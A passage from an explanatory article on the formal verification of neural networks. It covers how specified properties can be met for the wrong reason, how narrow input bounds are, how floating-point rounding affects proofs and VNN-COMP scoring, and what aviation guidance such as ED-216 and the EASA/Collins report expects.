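Someone still has to choose the right property. A network could satisfy the rule against "clear of conflict" by turning towards the intruder, as in the weak left turns that Sotoudeh and colleagues found on their slice. We could add a rule against such turns, but no list of rules covers every mistake unless it amounts to a complete reference. Some properties are also easy to satisfy for the wrong reason. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label never changes its answer when a pixel changes.

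The input bounds may not cover real use either. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a 4,000th of a degree. The best programs proved this for 93 of 100 cases, but a real robot's camera will move much further. For text, Flinkow and colleagues note that a small neighbourhood of one sentence's numerical representation may contain no other valid sentence.

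For image classifiers, proofs usually cover a small box around each test image. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to two grey levels per pixel would cause an error. This is much stronger than testing the images alone, but the 66.0% is still an estimate from a finite sample, and the proofs don't cover inputs between the boxes.

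Finally, the proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result gives 0, but if the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. A network usually adds much smaller numbers, but the last digits of each sum can still depend on the order of addition, which can differ between processors.

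This caused trouble in earlier competitions, where the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance. One program could then prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input has to meet its limits exactly. If the reference program's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns points but doesn't count against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the results reproducible, but borderline cases may still give different results on other systems.

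We can avoid most borderline cases by proving a stronger property. For example, if we know that rounding changes the output by less than 0.001, we can prove that the output is above 0.001 instead of just positive. PyRAT's developers say that the tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. If engineers compress the weights before deployment, they should verify the compressed network.

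### What aviation guidance requires

Aviation authorities already accept formal proofs for conventional software. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, published a supplement on formal methods, ED-216 (DO-333 in the United States). It lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if they show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. EUROCAE and SAE International have worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983.

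In a 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal methods for neural networks. A VNN-COMP benchmark from Collins applies such methods to networks that use 400 to 800 inputs to predict how much longer a piece of aircraft equipment will last. In 2026, seven programs solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, although listing all the regions of such a network would be infeasible.

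None of this guidance seems to require exact decision regions. Sound bounds can support a proof just as well, and engineers already have access to suitable programs. MathWorks, for instance, includes *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* in a tutorial for its commercial software. A list of regions may even be harder to justify than bounds. Because Hyperlyve discards very thin regions, its users would have to show separately that the network doesn't violate the property in those regions.
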